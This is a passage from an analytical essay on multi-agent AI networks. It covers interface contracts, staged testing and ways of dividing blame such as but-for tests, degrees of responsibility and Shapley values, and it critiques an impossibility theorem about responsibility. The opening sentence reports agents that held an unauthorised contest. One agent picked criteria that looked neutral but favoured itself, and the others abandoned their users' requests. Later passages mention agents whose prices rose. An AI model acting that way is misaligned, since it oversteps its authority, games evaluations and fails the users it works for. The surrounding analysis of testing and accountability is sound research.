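Even the truces had unintended results. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by holding a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, though nobody had authorised them to do so. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and when it won, the others abandoned what their users had asked for.

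### Specified interfaces

Engineers do build safe systems out of safe parts, which suggests that the problem may be poor specification. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a contract stating that if its inputs meet certain conditions, its outputs will meet others. If the contracts fit together, an engineer can prove that the whole system has a property without testing every possible case.

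This would fix the capacity example. The designer starts from the requirement that total use must not exceed 100%, and either gives each of the 50 agents a limit of 2% or has a scheduler refuse requests once the system is full. The 3% limit failed because nobody had derived it from a requirement on the whole system. Spera replies that contracts verify a fixed system against a property chosen in advance, while agents may keep gaining capabilities. That limits the method, but an insurer can still use it to prohibit the dangerous combinations it knows about.

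For agents built on language models, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources report recommends structured handoffs, in which agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In its example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent. If the request is passed as free text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot sends a form instead, the booking agent finds the airport and cabin class fields empty, so it stops and asks.

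Forms prevent misunderstandings only if both sides read the fields the same way, and the report warns that "deadline" or "authorised" may mean different things at different firms. The pricing experiments show a more basic limit. Agents could send each other only prices, which is about as narrow and well-specified as an interface can be, and prices still rose. To prevent that by contract, someone would have to specify what prices the whole market should produce and get competing firms to agree.

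### Testing the assembled network

One possible response is to test the whole network. The experiments above show that this can work, since each found its problem by running several agents together. For networks in which one organisation controls all the agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend four stages in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report. Each stage has more exposure to real consequences than the last: simple simulations, realistic tests in an isolated environment, a limited pilot, and full use with monitoring.

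Besides the agents, a simulation needs an environment that responds to their actions, the channels and databases they share, and the safeguards that will be in place. The agents need the same instructions, memory and tools as in real use. Fish and colleagues found that even a small change in the wording of instructions can alter the result. The simulation also has to run for many rounds, since agents respond to what has already happened.

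Testers can then change one thing at a time. They can add agents until the system breaks down, which would expose the capacity problem. They can also rephrase instructions without changing their meaning, cut off a tool, corrupt a message or insert a malfunctioning agent. A useful test for the insurer would be to put a false note in a claim's folder and count how many checking agents treat it as true.

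The same network can behave differently each time it runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that it is safe. If a failure occurs in one run out of 1,000, there is a 74% chance that it will not appear in 300 runs. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. To find rare failures, Reid and colleagues therefore prefer testing under deliberately difficult conditions to repeating ordinary tests many times.

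They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If the simulation shows no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor, so the tester could multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead. With a limit of 1% and a factor of five, the insurer would plan for failures in up to 5% of cases.

Long test runs produce more messages than people can check, so testers often use another language model as a judge. Reid and colleagues advise checking a sample of its verdicts against human ones, and repeating the check whenever the network changes. A judge from another supplier may still make the same mistakes as the agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer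 about 60% of the time.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues' agent had three types of updatable part. With ten versions of each, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions of at least two types, and one new version adds another 120. While the agent worked, they checked only the combinations relevant to its next action. They ran these checks on between a fifth and a third of actions, which reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27%. Such checks could supplement tests before release, which cover only the network as it was at the time.

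If the insurer substitutes test agents for the repair firms' agents, the results depend on how well the test agents imitate the real ones. A pilot in which a person approves each payment on real but inexpensive claims would help. But Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear only once people supervise less, so the insurer would have to withdraw the human checks gradually while continuing to measure the error rate.

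## Dividing responsibility among many agents

Even a well-tested network will sometimes fail. Suppose a repair firm's agent submits a claim for a bumper that nobody replaced. The insurer's three checking agents, each from a different supplier, all approve it, and the payment agent sends the money. When the insurer complains, each supplier can truthfully reply that the other two approvals were enough for payment, so nobody seems responsible for the mistake.

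This is a case of diffuse responsibility. The insurer knows the voting rule and how each agent voted, but it has no way to determine from those facts who should answer for what.

### Many hands, gaps and collective responsibility

Diffuse responsibility overlaps with the problem of many hands, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson named in 1980 and Bovens later described in public bodies. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum extended it to software, which large teams and several companies often build together. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) restates her argument that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault of their own, and that many hands make it hard to see who caused it. Part of this difficulty is a lack of information, which better records could reduce. Records would not settle the dispute over the bumper, because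 the insurer already has them.

A responsibility gap, by contrast, can arise with a single machine. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) credits the idea to Andreas Matthias, who introduced it in 2004. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that nobody can fully foresee or control a machine that keeps learning. He concluded that society would have to give up either such machines or human responsibility for what they do. Diffuse responsibility does not depend on learning, since three simple programs that approve any invoice with a date and a total would leave the insurer in the same position.

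Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or avoided it.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their decisions to one another. A claims manager might be unable to tell a customer why the agents rejected a claim.
- A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, which could happen if a state insurer used the same agents.
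- An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or do not act on it. Each supplier might assume that somebody else is testing the three agents together.

They add that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn, so many hands can be one source of a gap.

Collective responsibility means that a group as a whole is answerable, but it may be impossible to divide the responsibility among its members. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) recounts an argument the philosopher David Cooper made in 1968. A stew tastes good because of how its ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a definite portion of the flavour. Similarly, a group may be to blame although no member carries a definite portion of the blame. The three suppliers hardly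 form such a group, since they have no common plan and may not know of one another. The insurer is a better candidate because it can make decisions as one body.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings. An agent, including a software agent, is causally responsible for an outcome if its actions contributed to it. Someone is morally responsible if it would be fair to blame them, which can be true only of people and perhaps organisations. Someone is legally responsible if the law can punish them or make them pay. Legal responsibility varies between countries and can fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

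In the bumper case, causal contribution, blame and legal liability can fall on different parties. The checking agents' approvals contributed to the payment. A supplier deserves blame if it hid a known weakness in its agent, but perhaps not if it tested the agent carefully. Either way, a court might make the insurer bear the loss. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) also suggests that a person might have a moral duty to compensate a victim without deserving blame.

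### Where the but-for test fails

Under the usual test of causal responsibility, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test would work well if two checking agents had approved the claim and one had rejected it. Either approving agent could have prevented the payment by voting differently, so both would have caused it. The test gives a poor answer in three situations.

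In *overdetermination*, an outcome has more causes than it needs. For example, all three checking agents approve the false claim when two approvals are enough. The insurer would still have paid if any one of them had withheld approval, so none of them is responsible under the test.

In *preemption*, one cause brings about the outcome before another can. Suppose the insurer pays as soon as a second approval arrives. Agents A and B approve immediately, triggering the payment, and agent C approves a minute later. Without B's approval, C's would have triggered the payment, so the test clears B even though B's approval helped trigger it. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* discusses the same problem with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say Suzy broke the bottle, but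 the test clears her.

In *omission*, the harm happens because someone fails to act. Suppose the payment agent has instructions to hold all claims from firms under investigation, and it pays one anyway. It could have prevented the loss by holding the claim. But so could an employee who happened to open the file, or a rival insurer that knew about the firm and kept quiet. Too many parties meet the test, so the insurer has to ask which of them had a duty to act. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) therefore treats a missing message as a possible cause only where someone had a duty to send it.

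Richard Wright's NESS test, from legal scholarship, addresses overdetermination by counting an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with Halpern's own definition of causation. If agents A, B and C all approve an action that needs only two approvals, the test counts each approval as a cause, because each is a necessary element of a sufficient pair. But the test does not measure how much each approval contributed.

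### Three rules applied to one payment

To compare ways of measuring contributions, suppose the insurer counts all three votes at the same moment, so that none arrives too late. All three agents approve, and two approvals are enough.

The but-for test assigns no responsibility to any checking agent. If A, B or C alone switches to a rejection, the vote is 2–1 and the insurer still pays.

Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility* measures how close an act came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that act. The degree is then

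1/(k + 1),

or 0 if the act was not a cause at all. To make A's vote decisive, we only have to change B's vote to a rejection. The insurer would then pay if A approved and not if A rejected. One change is enough, so k = 1 and A's degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, B and C also have a degree of 1/2. In Chockler and Halpern's own example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five votes must change before any remaining vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

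The *Shapley value* divides a total among the members of a group. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation, and Friedenberg and Halpern use it to share out blame. They first score each possible group by whether its members could have prevented the outcome. One checking agent could not have stopped the payment by changing its vote, so a group of one scores 0. Any two could have, so groups of two or three score 1.

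Next, we let the agents join a group one at a time and blame whichever agent raises the score. There are six possible orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. The second agent to join always raises the score from 0 to 1. A comes second in two of the six orders, BAC and CAB, so its share of the blame is 2/6 = 1/3.

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For n agents, and a score v(S) for each group S, the share of agent A is

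the sum, over all groups S that include A, of [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without A)],

where |S| is the number of agents in S. For our three agents, this is

(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3.

The four terms stand for A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three together.

The degrees add up to 3/2 and the shares to 1. Each degree describes how close one vote came to being decisive, so the degrees need not add up to any particular number, whereas the shares divide a fixed total. If the false claim cost the insurer $3,000, each supplier would owe $1,000 under the Shapley value. If the bill were based on degrees instead, each would owe $1,500, and the insurer would collect $4,500, more than it lost.

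Friedenberg and Halpern require the agents' shares of blame to add up to the blame of the whole group (Efficiency). They also require that renaming the agents changes nothing, and that an agent's blame does not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or rises. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all three conditions. Friedenberg and Halpern note that Cooper would probably reject Efficiency, since he thinks some collective blame cannot be divided. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove that four axioms, including full allocation, are incompatible for some networks.

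### Who belongs in the calculation

The calculation so far leaves out the repair firm's agent, which could have prevented the loss by submitting an honest claim, and the insurer, which could have had a person check the claim. The table below adds both, assuming that the person would have noticed the fraud.

| Vote and parties | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
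| 3–0, checking agents only | Nobody | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| 2–1, checking agents only | Both approving agents | 1 for each approving agent, 0 for the other | 1/2 for each approving agent, 0 for the other |
| 3–0, with the repair firm's agent | The repair firm's agent | 1 for the repair firm's agent, 1/2 for each checking agent | 1/2 for the repair firm's agent, 1/6 for each checking agent |
| 3–0, with the repair firm's agent and the insurer | The repair firm's agent and the insurer | 1 for each of these two, 1/2 for each checking agent | 7/20 for each of these two, 1/10 for each checking agent |

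The but-for test looks much better when the calculation includes everyone. It then assigns responsibility to the agent that lied and to the firm that let the payment go through without a human check, but it still assigns none to the three checking agents.

A checking agent's Shapley share falls from 1/3 to 1/10 as the list grows, even though its conduct does not change. Suppliers would therefore have a reason to argue for a longer list. The agent's degree of responsibility stays at 1/2 regardless of the list's length, but it depends on the size of the panel. If a panel has five checking agents and needs three approvals, each agent's degree is 1/3 when all five approve by mistake. The insurer could therefore lower every supplier's degree by buying more agents, even if none of them became more careful.

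The division of responsibility also depends on what we count as one part. Suppose all three checking agents run on the same model and missed the false invoice because of the same flaw. Without the flaw, all three would have rejected the claim. The flaw therefore passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1, even though no single vote does. The insurer might then have a stronger complaint against the model's developer than against any of the three suppliers.

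Halpern accepts that different models of the same events can give different answers and that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage, because people who disagree can argue about which model describes the world better. That seems reasonable for a researcher or a court with time to hear both sides. It's less helpful for an insurer that wants a formula to settle disputes automatically, since the parties would first have to agree on the model.

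### From contribution to blame

Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. The measure leaves out what people intended and what else they could have done. It also misses part of what people mean by diffuse responsibility. If a candidate wins 100–99, each of the 100 people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1, the same as the only voter in a 1–0 election. The Shapley value separates these cases because it gives each of those 100 voters a share of 1/100.

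Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame* to account for what a person knew. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across all the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by likelihood. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

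For a supplier, this makes the relation between the agents' errors important. Take the earlier error rate of 5% for inflated claims, and suppose one supplier considers what will happen if its own agent approves such a claim. If it believes that the agents err independently, there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one of the others also approves, which would make its agent's vote decisive. There is a 0.25% chance that both do, which would give its agent a degree of 1/2. The degree of blame is

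(0.095 × 1) + (0.0025 × 1/2) ≈ 0.096.

If the supplier knows that the agents always err together, both of the others will certainly approve, and the degree of blame rises to 1/2. A supplier could keep the figure low by never finding out whether the agents share a blind spot. Chockler and Halpern's definition can account for this by using what someone should have known instead of what they did know. But the formula doesn't specify which tests a supplier should have run, so somebody must decide that separately.

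A group's blame also depends on how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman expects many others to overfish, so he believes that his own restraint would achieve nothing. Each is therefore hardly to blame as an individual, but the group may be very much to blame. The group's blame is low if no two fishermen speak the same language, and high if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing.

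Each supplier's share of 1/3 is based on the assumption that any two could have coordinated without difficulty. In practice, they might not know which other agents the insurer uses. The insurer does know, and could have tested the three agents together or sent some claims to a person. If the scores reflected how hard it is for the suppliers to coordinate, the Shapley value would shift much of the blame to the insurer.

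A rule that divides blame fairly may still create bad incentives. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several rules for agents that cooperate over a series of decisions. It finds that the Shapley value can assign an agent more blame after the agent changes its behaviour in a way that improves the overall result. A supplier charged according to its agent's share of the blame could therefore lose money by improving the agent.

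The alternatives that Triantafyllou and colleagues examined have other faults. One rule measures how much better the result would have been if a single agent had done its best while the others acted as they did. It never penalises an agent for improving, but it assigns little blame when several agents would have had to change together to improve the result. In the bumper case it assigns none, like the but-for test. The Banzhaf index, which gives every group equal weight, would assign each checking agent 1/2 and so blame them for more than the total loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that avoids both over-blaming and penalising improvement, but it leaves some of the blame unassigned.

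The choice of rule should probably depend on its purpose. The degree of responsibility seems suitable for deciding which agents to investigate, because it doesn't shrink as the number of other parties grows. The Shapley value is more suitable for dividing a bill, provided the parties agree beforehand on whom to include and watch for the incentive problem.

### The reply that people remain answerable

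Some philosophers would consider these calculations irrelevant. They argue that the people and firms that build and deploy agents remain answerable for them, so there is no responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this position deflationism. In Daniel Tigard's version, as *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises it, we can hold people responsible if we can trace the harm to them. If we cannot, there was never anyone suitable to blame, and the demand to blame someone is a mistake.

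Königs is more cautious. He allows that responsibility gaps may exist but argues that they cannot excuse carelessness or malice. He imagines an engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. If the vehicle makes a mistake and injures bystanders, she is to blame because she should have done more to prevent harm, even though she could not have predicted or controlled exactly what it would do. A gap could arise only where everyone took proper care, and Königs thinks that those who worry about gaps have not specified when this happens. He also sees little danger in such gaps, because careless people would still face blame, punishment and demands for compensation.

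This argument works well against an insurer that blames its software. The insurer bought the agents, chose the voting rule and removed the human check. If it never tested the agents together, it cannot excuse itself by pointing out that they acted on their own.

However, the reply concerns moral responsibility, and even there it shows only that careless and malicious people deserve blame, not how to divide the blame among several of them. For clarity, Königs has a single engineer design, build and operate the vehicle, and he sets the problem of many hands aside, though he expects some of his findings to carry over. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, argues that worries about gaps remain justified when several people are involved without any obvious collaboration. The insurer, its three suppliers and the repair firm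 fit that description fairly well.

Causal responsibility is a separate matter. Even if the insurer was careless, we don't yet know which agents misread the invoice or whether the carelessness contributed to the loss. A proper test of the three agents might not have included an invoice like this one. In that case, the insurer was at fault for skipping the test, but skipping it did not cause this loss.

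The reply does not settle legal responsibility either. Königs thinks the law should follow what is just, but what a firm actually owes depends on the country's laws.

It is also unclear who, if anyone, is responsible when everyone takes proper care. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, an instruction about profitability raised prices. This looks like the kind of case Königs asks for, because the effect was hard to foresee and neither merchant would have controlled the other's agent. A merchant who writes the same instruction today has a weaker excuse, because the results are public.

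Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) argue in *Mele's Digital Zygote* that whether a gap exists depends on whether we can separate a neural network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, and that in practice we cannot. There may be a middle position for the insurer, which can foresee that its agents will approve some false claims but not which ones. That is enough to give it a duty to test the agents together, measure their joint error rate and set money aside for mistakes, even if it does not deserve blame for each one.

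Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that deflationists pay too little attention to the other gaps, including the gap in active responsibility. Blaming the insurer after a loss does not ensure that anyone tests the agents beforehand, especially if each supplier believes testing is someone else's job. The insurer could state in its contracts who will test the agents together and who will repeat the test when a supplier changes its model.

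## An impossibility theorem about responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that for some networks no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They set out four conditions that any legitimate division should meet, and present a proof that no division can meet all four once AI agents in a feedback loop with people become autonomous enough. They call this the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem. Existing rules for dividing blame assign different shares to each party, and if the theorem holds, the insurer cannot always solve this by choosing the right rule.

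If the theorem is right, the insurer could not solve the problem with better contracts or audits and would have to change the network itself. The final steps of the proof are simple and correct, but an earlier step does not follow, and two of the four conditions are hard to defend.

### The four axioms

For a given outcome, let ρᵢ be the share of responsibility that party i bears, from 0 to 1. The parties include people and AI agents. The conditions, or axioms, are:

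- *Attributability*: a party bears responsibility only if it affected the outcome. If ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0, where CEᵢ is the difference the party's action made to the probability of the outcome.
- *Foreseeability bound*: a party's share cannot exceed its ability to foresee the outcome. In symbols, ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, where κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given the party's action and what it knew at the time.
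- *Non-vacuity*: at least one party bears a share that matters. For some i, ρᵢ ≥ τ, where τ is a minimum chosen in advance. If τ is 5%, this rules out giving 1% each to 100 parties.
- *Completeness*: the shares of all parties add up to 1, so no responsibility is left over.

### Autonomy and the feedback loop

The theorem applies only if the network contains a loop of influence that includes at least one person and one AI agent. The insurer's claims manager, its checking agent and a repair firm's agent could form such a loop. The manager sets the fraud rules, and the checking agent applies them. The repair firm's agent sees which claims succeed and changes how it writes the next ones, and the manager reads the new claims and revises the rules.

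Tibebu and Shemtaga give an agent four autonomy scores from 0 to 1, for how independently it forms beliefs, acts, evaluates outcomes and communicates. The theorem uses only the scores for beliefs and actions. *Executive autonomy* is how much weight the agent's behaviour gives to its own policy rather than to one aligned with what people want. *Epistemic autonomy* is the fraction of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that an outside observer cannot resolve. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two. If an agent always follows its own policy and an observer cannot resolve 80% of the uncertainty about its beliefs, its compound autonomy is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in the loop.

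### Deriving the threshold

Let |C| be the number of members in the loop. The proof has five steps.

1. Take an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. By attributability, everyone else has a share of 0.
2. To foresee this outcome, a member must predict what the others will do. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the agents' autonomy limits this ability, so that κᵢ ≤ 1 − Λ for every member.
3. By the foreseeability bound, each share is then at most 1 − Λ.
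4. All the shares together come to at most |C| × (1 − Λ).
5. Completeness requires a total of 1, so |C| × (1 − Λ) must be at least 1. Rearranging gives Λ ≤ 1 − 1/|C|.

If Λ is above 1 − 1/|C|, the axioms contradict one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that this contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. In a network with several such loops, they use the smallest, which has the lowest threshold.

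For the manager and the two agents, |C| = 3 and the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If both agents score 0.8, each member's share is at most 0.2. The three shares total at most 0.6, so at least 0.4 of the responsibility cannot go to anyone. An equal split of 1/3 each would satisfy completeness but break the foreseeability bound.

### Predicting an outcome without knowing the agents' beliefs

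The problem is in step 2. The proof sketch supports, at most, the claim that members have little information about what the autonomous agents will do. But κᵢ is a probability, and an outcome can be very probable even when nobody has special information about it. Someone who knows nothing about how a coin will land still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. If an overpayment is about as likely as heads, each member's κ is about 0.5, not 0.2 or less. The three limits then add up to 1.5, which is more than enough for full allocation. One version of the argument in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final bound omits that term.

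How broadly we describe the outcome also matters. Suppose a checking process wrongly approves 5% of inflated claims and receives 100 of them, with independent errors. The chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The manager can foresee this with near certainty, although she gives any particular inflated claim only a 5% chance of approval. Tibebu and Shemtaga apply their axioms to types of outcome, but do not specify how broad a type should be. Responsibility in the same network could therefore be easy to allocate for a broad type but impossible to allocate for a narrow one.

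### Foresight as a cap on responsibility

Rare outcomes produce low values of κ, which can make the axioms conflict even when no AI is involved. For example, a driver who looks at her phone on a quiet road might have a 1% chance of hitting someone. If she hits a cyclist, the foreseeability bound limits her share of the responsibility to 1%. Even if we count the cyclist as a party with equally poor foresight, 98% of the responsibility is left over. Most people would say the driver is responsible because she knew the risk and took it anyway.

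The axiom starts from a reasonable idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually treat suitable knowledge as necessary for moral responsibility, along with control. But this does not imply that someone who foresees a 1% chance of harm can bear at most 1% of the responsibility, because knowing about a serious risk may be enough for full responsibility.

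If the cap were based on what a party should have known, as Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can be, suppliers would no longer benefit from skipping tests. But the driver's cap would still be 0.01, because a careful person would also estimate the risk at 1%.

Strict liability, under which a firm can owe compensation without being at fault, has no such cap. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers defective products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and its definition of a product now includes software, as Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. Tibebu and Shemtaga could reply that their theorem is about legitimate accountability, not who pays. But strict liability is still relevant because they cite tort law in support of the axiom, and it is a major branch of that law.

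The driver example is also a counterexample to the paper's claim that networks without feedback loops always allow a legitimate division. For networks that have loops but fall below the threshold, the paper's proof that a division exists assumes that the parties' values of κ add up to at least 1. The paper attributes this assumption to the NESS test, but that test is for identifying causes and contains no such rule about probabilities.

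### Whether shares must add up to one

Under Completeness, responsibility is a fixed quantity, so one party's share shrinks when another's grows. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that this is a mistake. If two people independently shoot a victim, and either shot would have been fatal, neither becomes less responsible because the other fired too.

Tibebu and Shemtaga again appeal to the NESS test, which they say treats individual shares as parts of a whole. Richard Wright, who devised the test, helped to argue the opposite to the US Supreme Court. He was an attorney for the law professors who submitted the *Brief of Amici Curiae of American Law Professors in Support of Respondents* (Rothstein, 2002). In one of the brief's examples, three drops of poison are enough to kill a coffee drinker, and four people each carelessly add one. With only three people, each would clearly be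 fully responsible. The professors see no reason why a fourth careless person should reduce everyone's responsibility to a quarter. On their view, calling someone half responsible for an injury makes as much sense as calling them "50% pregnant", and percentages only compare wrongdoers with one another.

Joint and several liability, which can make each wrongdoer liable for the whole injury, rests on this view. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite it as evidence that the law rejects partial allocation. The law does reject it, but by allowing several people to be fully responsible at once, not by making their shares total 1.

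Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider requiring that only a fraction γ of the responsibility be assigned to someone, which changes the threshold to 1 − γ/|C|. In the loop of three, lowering γ from 1 to 0.6 raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.8, just enough to remove the contradiction when Λ is 0.8. They admit that the choice of γ is a question of values, but they prefer γ = 1 because they think nobody can tell a deliberate gap in responsibility from a failure of governance.

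However, there can be good reasons to leave some blame unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent should never receive more blame just because investigators do not fully know how it behaves. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, methods that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to uncertainty. An insurer that leaves some blame unassigned because its evidence is poor may therefore be acting responsibly.

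### Larger loops and parties outside them

The threshold rises with the size of the loop. The table shows the effect for agents with an autonomy of 0.8, if we accept the bound in step 2.

| Members of the loop | Threshold | Highest possible total of shares | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0 |

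Adding members to a loop usually makes responsibility harder to trace, yet it would apparently solve the insurer's problem, because each new member brings another allowance of up to 0.2 while nobody's foresight gets worse. In reality, members of a long loop have more behaviour to predict. Someone who had to predict eight agents correctly, with an independent 20% chance for each, would succeed about three times in a million. The bound in the proof allows for only one hard prediction, however many the loop requires.

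A more charitable reading is that 1 − Λ is only an upper limit, so a loop of ten might still have too little foresight to cover all the responsibility. This reading would save the claim that high autonomy prevents full allocation, but not the claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold.

Stranger still, the requirement for a human member implies that the insurer could make an ungovernable network governable by removing the only person in it. If the insurer removes the manager and lets the checking agent revise its own rules, the loop contains only AI agents, and Tibebu and Shemtaga regard a network without a mixed loop of people and AI as governable at any level of autonomy. Yet their argument about foresight, if it worked, would apply equally to a loop of AI agents.

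Step 1 also excludes important parties who can affect the loop's outcome from outside it. If a director tells the manager to cut costs, the manager may tighten the fraud rules, and the repair firm's agent will adapt. The supplier that trained the checking agent also affected the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that outsiders cannot affect the outcome because a change in their action does not alter the rules by which members respond, but such a change can still affect what members respond to. Attributability therefore gives no reason to exclude the director or the supplier.

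In the worked case, two of the three shares of responsibility belong to software, which cannot be held accountable. The third is the manager's and is at most 0.2, so people inside the loop could answer for at most a fifth of the outcome. A useful division would have to include the insurer and the suppliers, but the proof works only if such parties are left out.

### The mixture and contraction assumptions

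The theorem assumes that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of two policies. If its executive autonomy is a, the probability of each action is

(1 − a) × its probability under the human-aligned policy + a × its probability under the agent's own policy.

Tibebu and Shemtaga say this mixture fits language-model agents, which partly follow instructions and partly choose their own tools. But an agent often chooses a tool to follow an instruction, and it is unclear which of the two policies that action belongs to. They concede that the mixture is less natural for systems whose training contains human intentions only implicitly. Their calculations suggest that small departures from the mixture move the threshold only slightly. They also offer an alternative, which measures how well an observer's knowledge predicts an agent's actions. This avoids the division into two policies, but it still concerns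 information, so it does not repair step 2.

Epistemic autonomy also makes transparency more useful than Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest. They say transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility without reducing autonomy. Suppose the checking agent and the repair firm's agent begin to share their reasons with the manager before she acts, which halves their epistemic autonomy from 0.8 to 0.4. If their executive autonomy stays at 1, Λ falls to 0.4, the limits total 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the contradiction disappears. Tibebu and Shemtaga would count this as a reduction in autonomy, but the agents can still take every action they could take before, and most people would call the change transparency.

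The other main assumption is contraction, which means that disturbances shrink as they travel around a loop. Suppose the manager makes her rules stricter by one point, and the two agents' reactions lead her to add another half point. The next round adds a quarter point, and the total eventually settles at two points. If each round added more than the one before, the loop would never settle. The theorem covers only loops that settle, because the proof needs a unique equilibrium.

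Agents built on language models do not always behave this way. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked how the meaning of the text changed as loops ran. Depending on the prompt, the loops either settled in one region of meaning or kept diverging. The theorem uses a stricter notion of settling, but this result suggests that contraction needs testing in each case. In Anthropic's experiment with a shared codebase, some conflicts between agents never ended. The theorem does not cover loops like that, which are among the most worrying.

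### What 3,000 synthetic networks can confirm

Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random networks, each with five people, five AI agents and sparse, moderate or dense links. They drew the autonomy scores at random, found the smallest mixed loop and calculated the unassigned responsibility. It was zero in every network below the threshold and positive in every network above it that had a mixed loop. They report that this confirms the theorem.

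The simulation could not have produced a violation because of how Tibebu and Shemtaga calculated the unassigned part. They used 1 − |C| × (1 − Λ), counting negative values as zero, and this expression is positive exactly when Λ is above the threshold, 1 − 1/|C|. The simulation therefore confirms that the code agrees with the algebra. It did not measure whether anyone could foresee an outcome, so it could not have exposed the problem in step 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the experiments check only internal consistency, and that testing the model would require autonomy scores from networks in real use.

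Their three worked examples also use invented scores, and none starts above the threshold. The hospital example has a Λ of 0.175 and a threshold of 0.67, and the government example has no feedback loop. The third example, a trading network, comes close, with a Λ of 0.621. It crosses the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its agents' autonomy to represent a near-future system, and then a tenth of the responsibility is left over.

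### Coalitions and other responses

Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions as well as individuals. The manager and the two agents could jointly bear the 0.4 that none of them can bear alone. They leave the details to a companion paper. They also note that the contradiction disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, an approach they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. In the insurance case, either approach would still need someone to answer for the coalition. The insurer's manager, the insurer's software and a repair firm's software have no common leadership that a court or regulator could question.

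Blanchette accepts the theorem in a response and says he reached the same result independently. He applies it to legal proceedings about criminal risk scores, discrimination by algorithms and AI-assisted medical decisions, where courts had to decide although nobody could establish what caused what. He concludes that institutions should refuse to give a system authority where they cannot support causal attributions. That may be sensible advice, but causation is often hard to prove in court, and this difficulty does not show that the theorem applies. To show that it does, one would need to find a feedback loop and agents with measured autonomy above the threshold in each case.

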